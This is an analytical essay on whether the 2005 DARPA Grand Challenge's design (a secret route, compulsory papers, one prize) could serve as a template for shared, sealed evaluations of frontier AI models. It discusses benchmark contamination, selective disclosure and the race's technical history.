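# The 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge as a model for shared evaluation among AI developers

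## The race, AI benchmarks and the comparison between them

The 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge was a race for driverless vehicles through the desert around Primm, Nevada. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US Department of Defense, organised the race and offered $2 million to the team whose vehicle completed the 132-mile route fastest in under 10 hours. University groups, companies and amateurs built the entries. On October 8, 2005, 23 vehicles set off, and Stanford University's car, Stanley, won. Four others completed the route, one of them over the time limit. In DARPA's first race of this kind, in March 2004, the best vehicle had covered about 7 miles. DARPA required every team to submit a technical paper on its vehicle and published the papers.

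A reward like this is usually called an inducement prize. A sponsor announces in advance what it will pay to whoever first, or best, achieves a stated goal. The British government offered a famous one in 1714 for a way to find longitude at sea. The 2005 race was also winner-take-all, so the runner-up, about 11 minutes slower than Stanley, got nothing. Cohn's *On evaluating artificial intelligence systems* reviews some principles for inducement prizes by the computer scientist Stuart Shieber. One is that the standard should be absolute, so that being the best entrant on the day is not enough. DARPA's races followed this principle, and DARPA did not pay out the prize in 2004 because no vehicle completed the course.

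### Comparing AI models today

AI developers rarely compete in a shared event like the Grand Challenge. Instead, they use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. People can compare models using developers' own reports, public leaderboards or the work of outside testers.

A frontier developer (a company that trains models at or near the highest current capability) usually publishes a table of benchmark scores with each new model. Anthropic did so in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, counted 15 lines of scores in the company's comparison, with one of the two new models ahead on 13. Several lines had no score for Gemini 4 Carbon, a new model from Google. On FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a model's changes to real software are good enough to accept, Anthropic's model ran at a higher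 effort setting than Google's. This setting controls how much work a model puts into a task. On one cybersecurity test, the labs used different tasks under the same name.

The numbers can still be accurate. Anthropic's table put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 42.8% on FrontierCode, and Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, measured 42%. But the firm also found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on its overall index at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, so a comparison across effort settings can be very inaccurate.

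A leaderboard is a public ranking of models, either by benchmark scores or by head-to-head votes. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes how Chatbot Arena uses votes. A user writes a prompt, reads the answers of two unnamed models and picks the more helpful one, and the site uses the votes to calculate ratings like those of chess players. Artificial Analysis instead runs nine tests and averages the scores, giving a quarter of the weight each to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks that model first of 74.

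A single ranking hides how much the order of the models varies from test to test. In October 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 led the index with 58 points to GPT-6 Astra's 57, but six models each led at least one of the nine tests, and Astra was ahead of Opus on both science tests. Someone who cared more about science might well have ranked Astra above Opus. DARPA did not have this problem because it timed every vehicle on the same route.

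Outside testers include private organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Some of their work needs no special permission. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, for example, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated models that were already public. Testers have also examined models before release, mostly through external interfaces. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) dates a newer practice to March 2026, when METR first assessed a developer's internal systems with access like an employee's.

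Companies hold most of the power in these arrangements. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), few developers took part as of January 2026, all voluntarily, and the evaluators depended on the companies' goodwill. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude that frontier companies largely control what outsiders assess, who does it, who pays and what the public gets to read. An Illinois law of July 2026 will require yearly outside audits of large frontier developers, but only from 2028.

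Outside tests also tend to cover one company at a time. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run. AISI expects to test other labs' frontier models in the future. In a shared evaluation, by contrast, several rival developers would take the same test under the same rules, and the results would be disclosed.

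### Public, hidden and sealed tests

One problem that makes AI benchmark scores hard to trust is contamination, the presence of test tasks, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. Developers train on huge amounts of text from the web, so this can happen unintentionally, and a contaminated score partly measures how well the model remembers the tasks.

Selective disclosure means testing many versions privately and publishing only the best result. Singh and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta had tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. This practice can raise the published score through luck alone. Suppose that 27 versions are equally good, and that their measured scores vary independently around the true level in a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The highest score will then be, on average, about 2σ above the true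 level.

How much protection a test offers depends on who sees the questions, and when. Take a school exam:

- If the school prints the paper in advance and anyone can read it, the exam is a public test. Everyone can check that the questions are fair, and pupils can learn the answers by heart.
- If the school never releases the paper, the exam is a hidden test. Learning the answers becomes much harder, but no outsider can find out that question 7 had a mistake in it.
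- If the school opens the envelope on the day and publishes the paper afterwards, the exam is a sealed test. Pupils have to prepare broadly, and outsiders can still check the paper later. The school then has to write a new one for next year.

A sealed test for AI models also requires developers to commit to a fixed version of their model before anyone reveals the tasks, as *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) explains. Secrecy prevents contamination but not selective disclosure, because a company can try twenty versions on secret questions as easily as on published ones and report only the best result. The commitment prevents this as long as each developer gets only one entry.

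Leaderboards have lately moved from public tests towards hidden ones. Since October 2026, 60% of Artificial Analysis's index has come from private test sets or held-out answers, the first time these have made up the majority. This should reduce contamination but make the results harder for outsiders to check.

The 2005 race was much closer to a sealed exam than to a public benchmark, though it was open in some ways. DARPA published the rules and gave the teams the route of the qualifying course beforehand, and the teams knew that they would be driving on desert terrain. But DARPA revealed the race route only two hours before the start, and it had kept the teams out of the surrounding area since July. Cruz and Aji would go further and keep even the type of task secret. A public benchmark with a cash prize would be a poor copy of the race because it would leave out the secrecy.

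### The argument from the race

The argument for copying the race has four premises:

1. The race caused fast technical gains.
2. The race made the teams' methods visible.
3. Both effects came from the design of the race: a common course, compulsory disclosure and one prize.
4. AI developers resemble the 2005 teams closely enough for the same design to work on them.

If all four hold, a shared evaluation on DARPA's pattern should produce both technical gains and openness among AI developers.

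The main source on the technical gains is DARPA. Its report to Congress on the prize said the teams had improved so much between the two races "because of the competitive environment" (DARPA, 2006). Ten years after the first race, DARPA (2014) again credited the race with leading to new technologies, and with reviving prize contests as a way to promote innovation. DARPA is not a neutral judge of the prize, since it reports to the legislature that authorised the prize. The improvement itself is clear, because the vehicles either reached the finish or they didn't, but DARPA's claim that competition caused it is open to doubt.

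DARPA published the papers, but it is less clear how much a rival could learn from them. Stanford's team introduced its paper as a high-level overview suitable for the general public, which suggests that it left out a good deal.

The premise about design combines features that an organiser could adopt separately. Perhaps the compulsory papers produced all of the openness and the prize none, in which case an AI test could drop the prize and stay just as open. The 2004 race is also a problem for this premise, because it too had a common course and a single prize, though half the size, and it ended at mile 7. A defender of the design could reply that the 2004 failure taught the teams how to succeed in 2005. That may be right, but then repetition contributed to the success, and a one-off AI contest would lack it.

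The comparison's weakest premise seems to be that AI developers resemble the 2005 teams. Stanford's team was a group of about 50 students, faculty, alumni and sponsors' employees, formed for the race. Frontier developers sell what the test would measure, and they worry about helping competitors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, with the stated aim of removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. Developers may therefore be much more willing to accept a test that discloses only results than one that, like DARPA's, also requires entrants to explain their methods.

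### Faster capability or better public knowledge

A shared evaluation could aim to speed up progress in what AI models can do, to improve public knowledge of their abilities and safety, or both. Cohn similarly lists two purposes of AI competitions in general, driving progress and measuring the state of the art with a test that the systems' builders did not set. In 2005, DARPA set out to accelerate the technology and also valued the chance to compare many competing approaches directly.

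The jump from 7 miles to 132 is evidence that contests speed up a field, if the race caused it, but not that the race ranked the teams correctly. The evidence for the ranking is that results at the earlier stages (the teams' videos, DARPA's site visits and the qualifying runs) correlated with performance on the final route. This correlation would support the ranking equally well if the race had not advanced the technology.

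The two aims can also conflict. The more entrants stand to gain from a score, the more they will prepare for the test itself, and the less the score will indicate about anything else. Cohn warns that competitions can narrow a field's attention to problems that are easy to assess in a contest.

The conflict is worse with safety. A high score on AISI's simulated network means a model is good at breaking into computers. A prize for the highest score would reward the ability that worries people, and a developer who feared regulation might prefer to do badly. The race is little help here, because it measured whether a vehicle could get through the desert and how fast. DARPA acknowledged in 2006 that building a vehicle able to operate safely in all environments was still a challenge.

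Informing the public is probably a better reason to want a shared AI evaluation than speeding up progress. Companies already race each other to market, and capability is rising quickly without a government prize. In April 2026, a model completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network for the first time. By December, two models had completed the institute's hardest simulated attack.

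### What each kind of evidence can show

Four kinds of evidence bear on the argument, and they have different weaknesses.

- **The record of the race** can establish what the vehicles did and what the teams published. But it is a single case. There was no second 2005 in which DARPA offered no prize, so the record alone cannot settle what the prize caused.
- **Economic theory** can work out what follows from given assumptions, for instance whether paying only the winner puts off weaker entrants. Whether AI companies fit the assumptions is a separate question.
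- **Experiments** can isolate causes. A researcher who assigns different prizes or disclosure rules at random can see what difference they make. The participants usually compete for modest sums over a short time, though, which is a long way from a company with a product to protect.
- **Observation of the AI industry** covers the right companies with the real stakes. The trouble is that the companies choose which tests to take and which scores to publish. Anthropic's 13 leads out of 15 came from a table whose rows Anthropic had picked.

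## The rules and results of the 2005 race

No vehicle finished DARPA's first race, held on March 13, 2004. Fifteen driverless vehicles competed on a 142-mile route through the Mojave Desert for a $1 million prize, which would go to the fastest to finish in under ten hours. Carnegie Mellon University's entry went furthest, about 7 miles, before it took a hairpin turn too fast. One vehicle hit a fence, another backed away from some sagebrush, and a few never moved. Even so, DARPA told Congress in March 2006 that many people considered the event a success because of the interest it created.

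Team Overbot (2005), a Californian team preparing for the second race, called the first an "embarrassing debacle". It argued that because most of the course ran along dirt roads, the biggest problem was staying on a road whose edges might be hard to see.

DARPA announced the second race in June 2004 and doubled the prize. On August 2, DARPA (2004) published draft rules and asked for comments by September 1. More than 550 people came to a conference in Anaheim in August to discuss them, and DARPA (2004) promised the final version for October 1, a year before the race. The rules for the 2004 race had been less stable, and Team Overbot's *Public document archive* contains several versions of them.

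### From 195 applications to five finishers

The permit for the land allowed only 25 vehicles on the route, so DARPA had to turn most teams away, which it did in stages.

| Stage | Teams | What DARPA looked at |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Application (by February 11, 2005) | 195 | Compliance with the entry conditions |
| Video | 136 | Five minutes of film showing the vehicle's progress |
| Site visit (May 2005) | 118 | Three runs on a standard course of about 200 metres |
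| Qualifying event (September 28 to October 5) | 43 | Repeated runs on a 2.5-mile course |
| Race (October 8 and 9) | 23 | Distance and time on the 132-mile route |
| Finished the route | 5 | Four of them within ten hours |

Of the 195 applicants, 160 were new to the contest. At least two of DARPA's technical staff scored each video submitted, on criteria such as whether the vehicle suited the desert and whether its sensors seemed to work. The scoring eliminated few applicants, and the largest group lost at this stage was the 59 who sent no video.

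The site visits were much more selective. Two government staff spent two and a half hours with each team. They watched the vehicle drive the 200-metre course, which had turns and obstacles, and assessed the team's plans for staff, money and testing. DARPA invited 40 teams to the qualifying event and named nine alternates. It visited the alternates again in August and admitted three of them.

The qualifying event took place at the California Speedway in Fontana. The course included a narrow cattle gate, a steep hill, a vehicle to pass and a 100-foot tunnel that blocked GPS signals. DARPA offered every team at least three runs. The first vehicle to try the course completed it, which DARPA took as a sign that the whole field was much better than in 2004.

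DARPA gave Congress no coefficients for the correlations it found between these stages and the race, so their strength is hard to judge. The correlations also cover only the teams that DARPA let through. A team rejected in May never drove the desert route, and might have done better there than DARPA expected. But removing the weakest teams usually makes a correlation look smaller, so the video and site-visit scores may have been better predictors than the race results suggest.

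The individual results fit DARPA's account fairly well. Five teams completed all their qualifying runs. Four of them finished the desert route, and the fifth, Axion Racing, drove 66 miles, the seventh-best distance. The big exception was Gray Team from Louisiana, which completed only one of its four qualifying runs but came fourth in the race.

The teams had the Speedway course in advance, so in this case a public test predicted performance on a secret one. But everyone at the Speedway knew that an unknown route was coming three days later, so this result doesn't show that public tests are usually good enough. A team that tuned its vehicle only to the Speedway might have reached the starting line, but it would have gained little from being there.

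### What the teams knew before race day

The route was secret, but DARPA told the teams a good deal about what kind of route to expect:

- The course would be at most 175 miles of desert. Both races included dirt roads, mountain passes and a little paved road, according to Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues (2006), in *Stanley*, the Stanford team's account of its vehicle.
- An ordinary four-wheel-drive pickup truck could physically drive all of it. Stanford took this as a hint to treat the problem as one of software and to buy a standard car.
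- No underpass would be narrower than 10 feet or lower than 9 feet.
- There would be obstacles on the route. At the Anaheim conference, DARPA's programme manager warned that satellite positioning alone would not be enough and told entrants not to turn off their sensors.

The teams could also practise on the 2004 course. In July 2005 the blogger jjwiseman (2005) noted in *July Grand Challenge Runs* that Stanford claimed to have driven all but three miles of it. The 2005 race used a different route, so easier ground could explain some of the improvement from 7 miles to 132. Stanford's claim suggests that easier ground was not the main reason, since its vehicle could apparently handle nearly all of the old route too. But the claim is weaker evidence than a race result, because Stanford knew that route in advance and a safety driver could sit in the car and take over during development.

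The race area was already off limits when DARPA told the teams in August roughly where the route would be, so that they could arrange travel. DARPA handed out the route itself as a computer file on a CD two hours before the start. According to Scientific American's *Innovations from a Robot Rally*, the file listed 2,935 waypoints for the vehicle to pass through, on average one every 237 feet. It also set speed limits and the width of the corridor in which the vehicle had to stay, which ranged from 3 to 30 metres. A vehicle that strayed far outside the corridor risked disqualification.

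With the file, no vehicle had to work out how to get from the start to the finish. Thrun and colleagues describe the race as mainly a test of finding the road and avoiding obstacles at high speed. The teams did not have time to rehearse on the actual roads and learn where the ruts and poles were.

The route became public soon after the race. On October 11, three days after the start, jjwiseman (2005) plotted it in *Grand Challenge 2005 Route in Google Earth* using coordinates from a Carnegie Mellon web page, but was not sure they were DARPA's official ones. This gave outsiders far more to study than a permanently hidden test would.

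### How the Red Team used its two hours

Many teams copied DARPA's file onto their vehicles unchanged. Carnegie Mellon's Red Team, which entered two vehicles, Sandstorm and H1ghlander, did something much more elaborate.

Near the start, the team had set up a mobile office with 13 route editors, three people to set speeds, three managers, a statistician and a strategist. They had a database of 1.8 terabytes, containing satellite and aerial photographs, elevation models and laser scans of roads. To collect the scans, the team had driven nearly 3,000 miles around the Mojave. When the CD arrived, the work went as follows:

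1. Software laid DARPA's waypoints over the photographs and maps, and turned the corners into smooth curves.
2. It calculated a safe speed for each curve. It also lowered the highest permitted speeds to limits that the team had worked out in months of desert trials.
3. It cut the route into segments, and a manager gave each editor one to work on.
4. The editors adjusted the line through tight turns, as a racing driver would, and moved it away from cliff edges. They marked gates, washouts and underpasses as slow, and paved roads and dry lake beds as very fast.
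5. Managers passed the segments around until at least four people had checked each one.
6. The team's leader, William "Red" Whittaker, chose a total time for each vehicle, and the system adjusted the speeds to match. He ordered 6.3 hours for H1ghlander and 7.0 for Sandstorm.

None of this broke the rules. DARPA banned human help once a vehicle had started, but people could edit the file however they liked before that. Gutierrez, Galatali and colleagues (2005) explain in *Preplanning for high performance autonomous traverse of desert terrain* that good human drivers slow down for rough ground they can see or remember, and that robots at the time could not do this without a plan made in advance. The Red Team's results therefore reflected the judgement of about 20 people as well as the performance of its two robots.

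It is unclear how much the planning helped. Team Overbot had argued before the race that planning a route by hand was "not greatly helpful", partly on the evidence of Carnegie Mellon's attempt in 2004. Yet both Red Team vehicles finished in 2005, while 18 others broke down or got stuck. Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues (2006), in *A Robust Approach to High-Speed Navigation for Unrehearsed Desert Terrain*, credit the planning with making the vehicles more reliable. They also report that the robots had covered more than 3,500 km of desert trails before the race, which could explain much of the reliability on its own. Sandstorm finished about five minutes behind Whittaker's target. H1ghlander had mechanical trouble and missed its target by almost an hour. If it had met the target, it would have beaten Stanley by about 35 minutes.

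The Red Team's preparation points to two weaknesses a secret test can have. The team could not know which roads DARPA would choose, so it gathered data on as much of the desert as it could. This is a reasonable way to prepare when the set of possible tests is small enough to survey and the entrant has enough money to do it. Closing the race area also kept vehicles out but did not stop teams from using satellite photographs.

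The other weakness was that teams received the CD two hours before the start. If DARPA had handed it over five minutes before, the office full of editors would have been nearly useless. The gap presumably had practical uses, since teams had to load the file and check that their vehicles had read it correctly. An AI developer that saw the tasks two hours before running its model could also have its staff work on them, and the score would then partly reflect their efforts.

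### What happened in the race

The vehicles left at five-minute intervals from 6:40 a.m., with the best performers at the Speedway mostly going first. DARPA's staff followed each one in a pickup truck. When a faster vehicle caught a slower one, the staff paused the slower one to let the other pass, and DARPA left the pauses out of the official times. Stanley started second and passed H1ghlander near the 100-mile mark.

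DARPA published the distance that every vehicle covered. Its table lists the Red Team's second vehicle, H1ghlander, as Red Team Too.

| Place | Team | Miles | Average speed (mph) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Stanford Racing | 132 | 19.1 |
| 2 | Red Team | 132 | 18.6 |
| 3 | Red Team Too | 132 | 18.2 |
| 4 | Gray Team | 132 | 17.5 |
| 5 | TerraMax | 132 | 10.2 |
| 6 | ENSCO | 81 | |
| 7 | Axion Racing | 66 | |
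| 8 | Virginia Tech | 44 | |
| 9 | Virginia Tech Rocky | 39 | |
| 10–23 | 14 other teams | 1 to 29 | |

TerraMax, a truck made by Oshkosh, was still about 50 miles from the finish at sunset. DARPA stopped it to protect the crew following it, left it in the desert overnight with its engine running, and let it finish the next day. It took nearly 13 hours of driving to complete the course, which was too long to win the prize.

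All but one of the 23 vehicles beat the best distance of 2004. This is probably a better measure of the field's progress than the winner's result, because a single success could be a fluke. The median vehicle covered 26 miles, which was only about a fifth of the route but still nearly four times the best distance of 19 months earlier.

Some of the distances are poor evidence of how well a vehicle's software could drive, because they also depended on parts that broke. Team DAD stopped at 26 miles when vibration loosened a wire in its laser scanner. CajunBot's brake motor burned out at 17 miles, during a pause of about fifty minutes. Other traffic on the course could also affect the distances. DARPA considered all the vehicles mechanically capable of finishing and called the contest largely a software race, which seems right about the designs but understates the effect of mechanical and electrical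 failures on the results.

The order of the leading vehicles is also less certain than it looks. Stanley won in just under 6 hours 54 minutes, about 11 minutes ahead of Sandstorm, a margin of less than 3%. Each vehicle drove the route only once, so nobody can tell how much the times would have varied in a repeat race. Mechanical trouble alone slowed H1ghlander by more than the winning margin. The speed limits also narrowed the gaps between times, because even a perfect vehicle would have needed about six hours. The race was very good at separating vehicles that could cross the desert from those that could not, but it was much less reliable at ranking the best three, even though that ranking decided who won the entire $2 million prize.

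### What the teams disclosed, and what they kept

The compulsory technical papers had to describe each vehicle's architecture, sensors, computing and testing plan. They were written before the race, so they covered designs, plans and early tests but could not explain why a vehicle succeeded or failed in the desert. Team Overbot dated its 2005 paper August 25, more than a month before the race, and promised a more detailed one when there were results to discuss. Stanford's paper still called its vehicle, Stanley, a semi-finalist.

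The first race shows how a team could disclose its methods without immediately helping its rivals. Team Overbot's *Technical paper required by the rules of the DARPA Grand Challenge* (2003) carried restrictions on its use that expired on March 13, 2004, the day of the race, so rivals could read it only in time for the 2005 race. A similar delay might suit AI companies, but only if the information loses most of its commercial value before its release.

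DARPA did not vouch for the teams' papers. Its published copy of *Technical Paper for DARPA Grand Challenge*, by another entrant, SciAutonics, carries a notice that the agency "cannot guarantee the accuracy or reliability" of the contents. A team that exaggerated would still have had to race in the desert afterwards, with public results, but a poor result would not have shown readers which of its claims was wrong.

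The most useful disclosures seem to have been voluntary, so DARPA's disclosure rule does not explain all of the teams' openness. In 2006 the Stanford team published a 32-page journal article that described Stanley's software, about 30 programs running in parallel, in far more detail than the paper DARPA had required from the team. Carnegie Mellon's report on route planning came out in December 2005, two months after the race. Team Overbot kept a public archive of its code. University researchers build careers on publishing, and once the prize had been won, they had little reason to hide their work.

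People also talked to each other. DARPA set aside time for networking at the Anaheim conference, and it reported that the garages at the Speedway led to productive technical exchange. Some of this must have been easier because the vehicles stood in plain view, where anyone could count the lasers on Stanley's roof.

The disclosure requirements that DARPA described to Congress did not cover source code, maps or recorded driving data, which could have been very useful to a rival. One of Stanley's six computers logged data during the race, and the Red Team had 1.8 terabytes of data from the desert. A competitor who read about the Red Team's method would still have had to drive thousands of miles to copy it.

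DARPA was also selective about which of its own records it published. Its report gives a distance for every finalist, including the team that went one mile. For the 20 teams that DARPA eliminated at the Speedway, during the National Qualification Event (NQE), the table says only "NQE only". The report also leaves out the teams' scores from the videos and site visits. An outsider could use the report to check the result of the race, but not whether DARPA had picked the right finalists.

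### Funding, safety and multiple entries

No team could charge its costs to a government contract. Teams could use software libraries, test ranges and other resources that the government had paid for, but only if every team had equal access to them. Each team had to certify that it complied. These rules stopped defence contractors from building their entries with public money, but they did not give the teams equal resources. Stanford's main sponsors were Volkswagen's research laboratory in California, the venture capital firm Mohr Davidow, Android and Red Bull. Science Applications International Corporation, a large defence contractor, helped build the Red Team's planning system.

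Well-sponsored university teams took the first three places, but resources did not fully determine how well a team did. Team DAD, which had only two men, built a spinning sensor with 64 lasers and got further than half of the finalists. The Indy Robot Racing Team had more than 100 engineers, but its jeep ran over hay bales and caught fire at the Speedway.

Before the qualifying event, DARPA lent each team an emergency stop, a wireless switch that let DARPA staff halt the vehicle from a distance. Each team had to install the device and pass a safety test before DARPA would assess how well its vehicle drove. For the 2004 race, DARPA had already revised its *Rules*, after feedback from potential entrants, so that teams no longer had to develop their own emergency stops.

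The emergency stop earned no points, and teams could not make up for a faulty one by driving faster. That is a strong argument for handling safety this way, but teams also had no competitive reason to exceed the minimum. The device depended on DARPA's staff always being close behind, ready to use it. It protected people from vehicles that might do something dangerous, but a vehicle could pass the test without being any better at avoiding danger itself.

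DARPA also let a university enter more than one vehicle. Carnegie Mellon and Virginia Tech each had two in the final, and so two chances at the prize. If two equally good vehicles have independent, normally distributed times with standard deviation σ, the faster one will beat their shared mean time by σ/√π on average, or about 0.56σ. This is much smaller than the advantage of roughly 2σ from picking the best of 27, and DARPA published both results, so everyone could see there had been two attempts. The Red Team may have used its second vehicle as a hedge. Whittaker set a fast target time for H1ghlander and a cautious one for Sandstorm, and Sandstorm finished ahead of H1ghlander.

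### What the race cost

DARPA spent about $7.8 million to run the event, nearly four times the prize. The money paid for contractors, the 118 site visits, surveys of possible routes and the wildlife on them, radio and tracking networks, the emergency stops, and the lease of 30 pickup trucks. More than 200 people worked on the event in its final two weeks. DARPA saved some money by refurbishing equipment from 2004. About 100 government employees also helped. Their salaries do not appear in the list of expenses, so the full cost to the government was probably higher.

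The teams paid for the vehicles themselves. The 43 semi-finalists had more than 1,000 members between them, many of whom gave up a lot of their own time. DARPA therefore got far more engineering than its $9.8 million would have bought directly. But the $2 million prize is a poor guide to the cost of running a similar contest, because most of DARPA's spending went on making the test safe, secret until the morning of the race, and the same for everyone.

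## How much of the progress in self-driving came from the race

Stanford's team measured how far its vehicle, Stanley, drove on average between failures that required a person to take over. The average was about 1 mile in December 2004 and 20 miles by July 2005, and the last 418 miles before the qualifying event had no such failures. These measurements are better evidence of fast progress than the two race results because they follow one vehicle through many tests. But they give little evidence of what caused the progress, which depends partly on what the team invented for the race and what it could take from earlier research.

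### How Stanley found the road

Five laser scanners on Stanley's roof pointed forwards and down at different angles. Each measured distances along a line across the ground ahead, and as the car moved, the lines added up to a three-dimensional picture of the terrain. The software divided the ground into a grid and marked a cell as an obstacle if it contained two nearby points whose heights differed by more than 15 cm. It marked other cells as drivable if they had readings and as unknown if they had none.

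This simple rule worked badly because the software had to know exactly how the car was tilted to place a reading on the map. An error of half a degree moves a point 30 metres away up or down by about 26 cm, enough to make flat ground look like an obstacle. In the team's test data, the rule marked 12.6% of drivable ground as blocked. Positioning equipment good enough to avoid the problem cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

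Thrun and colleagues found that the size of the error depended on the time between the two readings. The error in the tilt estimate drifts gradually, so two readings taken at nearly the same moment have almost the same error, which cancels out when the software compares them. The team therefore modeled the height difference between readings at times *k* and *m* as normally distributed, with variance proportional to |*k* − *m*|. The software then used a probability test to decide whether the difference came from a real obstacle.

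The test depended on several values that the team did not know in advance, such as how quickly the error grows. To tune them, the team had a person drive the car over clear ground. The software labelled everything the car had driven over as drivable and a strip on either side as obstacles. It then adjusted one value at a time and kept the changes that made the test's results match the labels better. Many of the strip labels were wrong, because much of the desert beside a road is flat, but they were good enough for tuning. Nobody had to label the terrain by hand.

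On separate test data, the new test and the tuning together cut false obstacles from 12.6% of drivable ground to 0.002%. The share of the side strips marked as obstacles only fell from 22.6% to 22.0%, so the improvement did not come from simply ignoring obstacles. The strips are a crude check, though, because they were mostly flat. The figures also don't show how often the map missed a real rock, or how much of the improvement came from the new test and how much from the tuning.

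The lasers could reliably detect obstacles only about 22 metres ahead, which was enough for 25 mph. From the 2004 course, the team estimated that Stanley would need to reach 35 mph. A colour camera could see beyond 70 metres, but the look of a desert road changes with the surface, the light and the dust on the lens. The team's solution was to use the lasers to teach the camera system what the road looked like at that moment:

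1. The software picked a patch of ground 10 to 20 metres ahead that the laser map showed to be drivable.
2. It found the same patch in the camera image and sorted the pixels into a few clusters of similar colour.
3. It merged these with the clusters it had stored. A familiar colour adjusted an existing cluster slightly, and an unfamiliar one started a new cluster, replacing the one with the least support if the memory was full.
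4. It marked pixels elsewhere in the image as road if their colour was close to a stored cluster and their region connected to the original patch.

At the Speedway, the system adapted from pavement to grass in less than a second. On mountain roads, it recognised 88% of the drivable ground at 10 to 20 metres but only 55% beyond 50 metres. The team compared two learning methods for the camera and found neither clearly better. It did not compare the camera's performance before and after learning.

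Stanford used the camera to limit the speed of its car, Stanley, but not to steer, because colours can change on flat ground. If the camera system found no clear road within 40 metres, Stanley slowed to 25 mph, at which it could rely on the lasers alone.

Stanley always drove at the lowest of three recommended speeds. The first was based on DARPA's limits and the sharpness of the turns, the second on a program that watched for faults such as a lost GPS signal, and the third on how steep and rough the ground was. The shock from a bump grows roughly in proportion to speed, so if a rut shook the car twice as hard as the team allowed, halving the speed would bring the shock from the next similar rut down to the limit. Stanley then sped up gradually. It hit the first rut too fast, but the rule worked well where many ruts were close together. The team chose the maximum shock and the rate of recovery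 to match how a person drove over rugged ground.

In the race, limits calculated in advance set Stanley's speed for 68% of the route. Rough or steep ground slowed it for another 18%, and the camera system slowed it for 13%. Without the camera, Stanley could not have exceeded 25 mph, and the team calculated that it would have finished in about 7 hours 5 minutes. Sandstorm's time was almost the same, so Stanley may have won the $2 million prize because of the camera.

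Much of the technology in Stanley, Stanford's winning car, drew on earlier work. The camera system built on road-finding research from the early 1990s, and the planning and control system resembled one from 1998. Stanley's programs exchanged messages using a toolkit from Carnegie Mellon, Stanford's main rival. Thrun and colleagues acknowledge that the overall software design was conventional, and they credit the win to machine learning and extensive testing.

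The race therefore seems to have produced some clever new methods, but its larger effect on Stanley was probably to get many existing ideas working together reliably. DARPA wanted this integration. Its *Report to Congress* (2006) calls research on individual components valuable, but says the competition emphasized complete vehicles that worked at realistic speeds.

### What spread after the race

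The most influential hardware in the 2005 race may have been the laser scanner built by David Hall of Team DAD, which placed twelfth. Hall ran Velodyne Acoustics, a maker of stereo and home cinema equipment. According to Route Fifty's *Engines of change* (2007), he and his brother Bruce found shortcomings in the available laser scanners while working on their vehicle. Most teams mounted forward-facing scanners on the front of the car, but Hall put his spinning 64-laser unit on the roof, where it scanned in every direction. According to Velodyne Lidar, which later sold the sensor, Hall decided to enter in February 2005 and the first prototype was installed in September, a month before the race.

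Hall then gave up racing to sell the sensor. Halterman and Bruch explain in *Velodyne HDL-64E LIDAR for Unmanned Surface Vehicle Obstacle Detection* that the commercial version, the HDL-64E, was meant for vehicles in DARPA's next race, the 2007 Urban Challenge. Five of the six finishers used it, including the winner, according to Vision Systems Design's *Velodyne donates lidar and robotic artifacts to Smithsonian*. Austin Robot Tech, which was eliminated at the Speedway in 2005, kept its old car for 2007 and added the new sensor, as its *DARPA Urban Challenge Technical Report* describes. Google's first self-driving prototype also used the HDL-64E, according to Velodyne Lidar's timeline.

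Hall's laser scanner is probably the best evidence that the race caused something that would not have happened otherwise, or at least not so soon. A stereo manufacturer had no obvious reason to build a laser scanner for cars in 2005 except to enter the race, though somebody else might have built a similar sensor a few years later. The prize money can't have had much to do with the sensor's spread, because Team DAD won none of it. The race gave Hall a problem to work on, and then customers who were preparing for the next race. The ranking also did not reflect the sensor's importance.

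The race also affected careers. TechYes' *Velodyne lidar mapping self driving car david hall interview* (2017) credits DARPA's contest with convincing some participants that driverless cars were achievable, and reports that the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams later helped found the projects at Google and Uber. The race's contribution here is harder to judge, because both universities already had strong robotics researchers and companies might have hired them anyway. But the race did show those companies who could make a whole vehicle work.

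The military results were more modest. Oshkosh, whose TerraMax truck came fifth in 2005, later developed an unmanned TerraMax for the Marine Corps. In 2014, DARPA listed this project among the efforts that followed the races, along with work on smaller Marine Corps vehicles by TORC Robotics, which had finished the 2007 race. DARPA acknowledged that the races' effects on the technology were not easy to quantify.

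### What the teams wanted and what they spent

Two case studies compare DARPA's races with other prizes. *Managing Innovation Prizes in Government* (Kay, 2011), written for the IBM Center for the Business of Government, compares them with the Ansari X Prize for private spaceflight and a NASA contest for lunar landers, using documents, questionnaires and interviews with the prizes' managers. *Prizes as a Means to Foster Innovation*, Schroeder's master's thesis at the Colorado School of Mines, compares the races with the X Prize and a $30 million prize for an efficient refrigerator. Schroeder checked propositions from economic papers on prizes against documents and telephone interviews with the organisers, including DARPA managers Tom Strat and Colonel Jose Negron.

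Both studies found that prize money was only one reason to enter. Kay lists reputation, knowledge and commercial opportunities among the reasons for entering prize contests, and reports that DARPA considered offering a reward other than cash. Universities and companies could use the races to show that they led the field. Schroeder suggests that teams may also have entered in the hope of winning later contracts from DARPA, which had a budget of about $2 billion a year.

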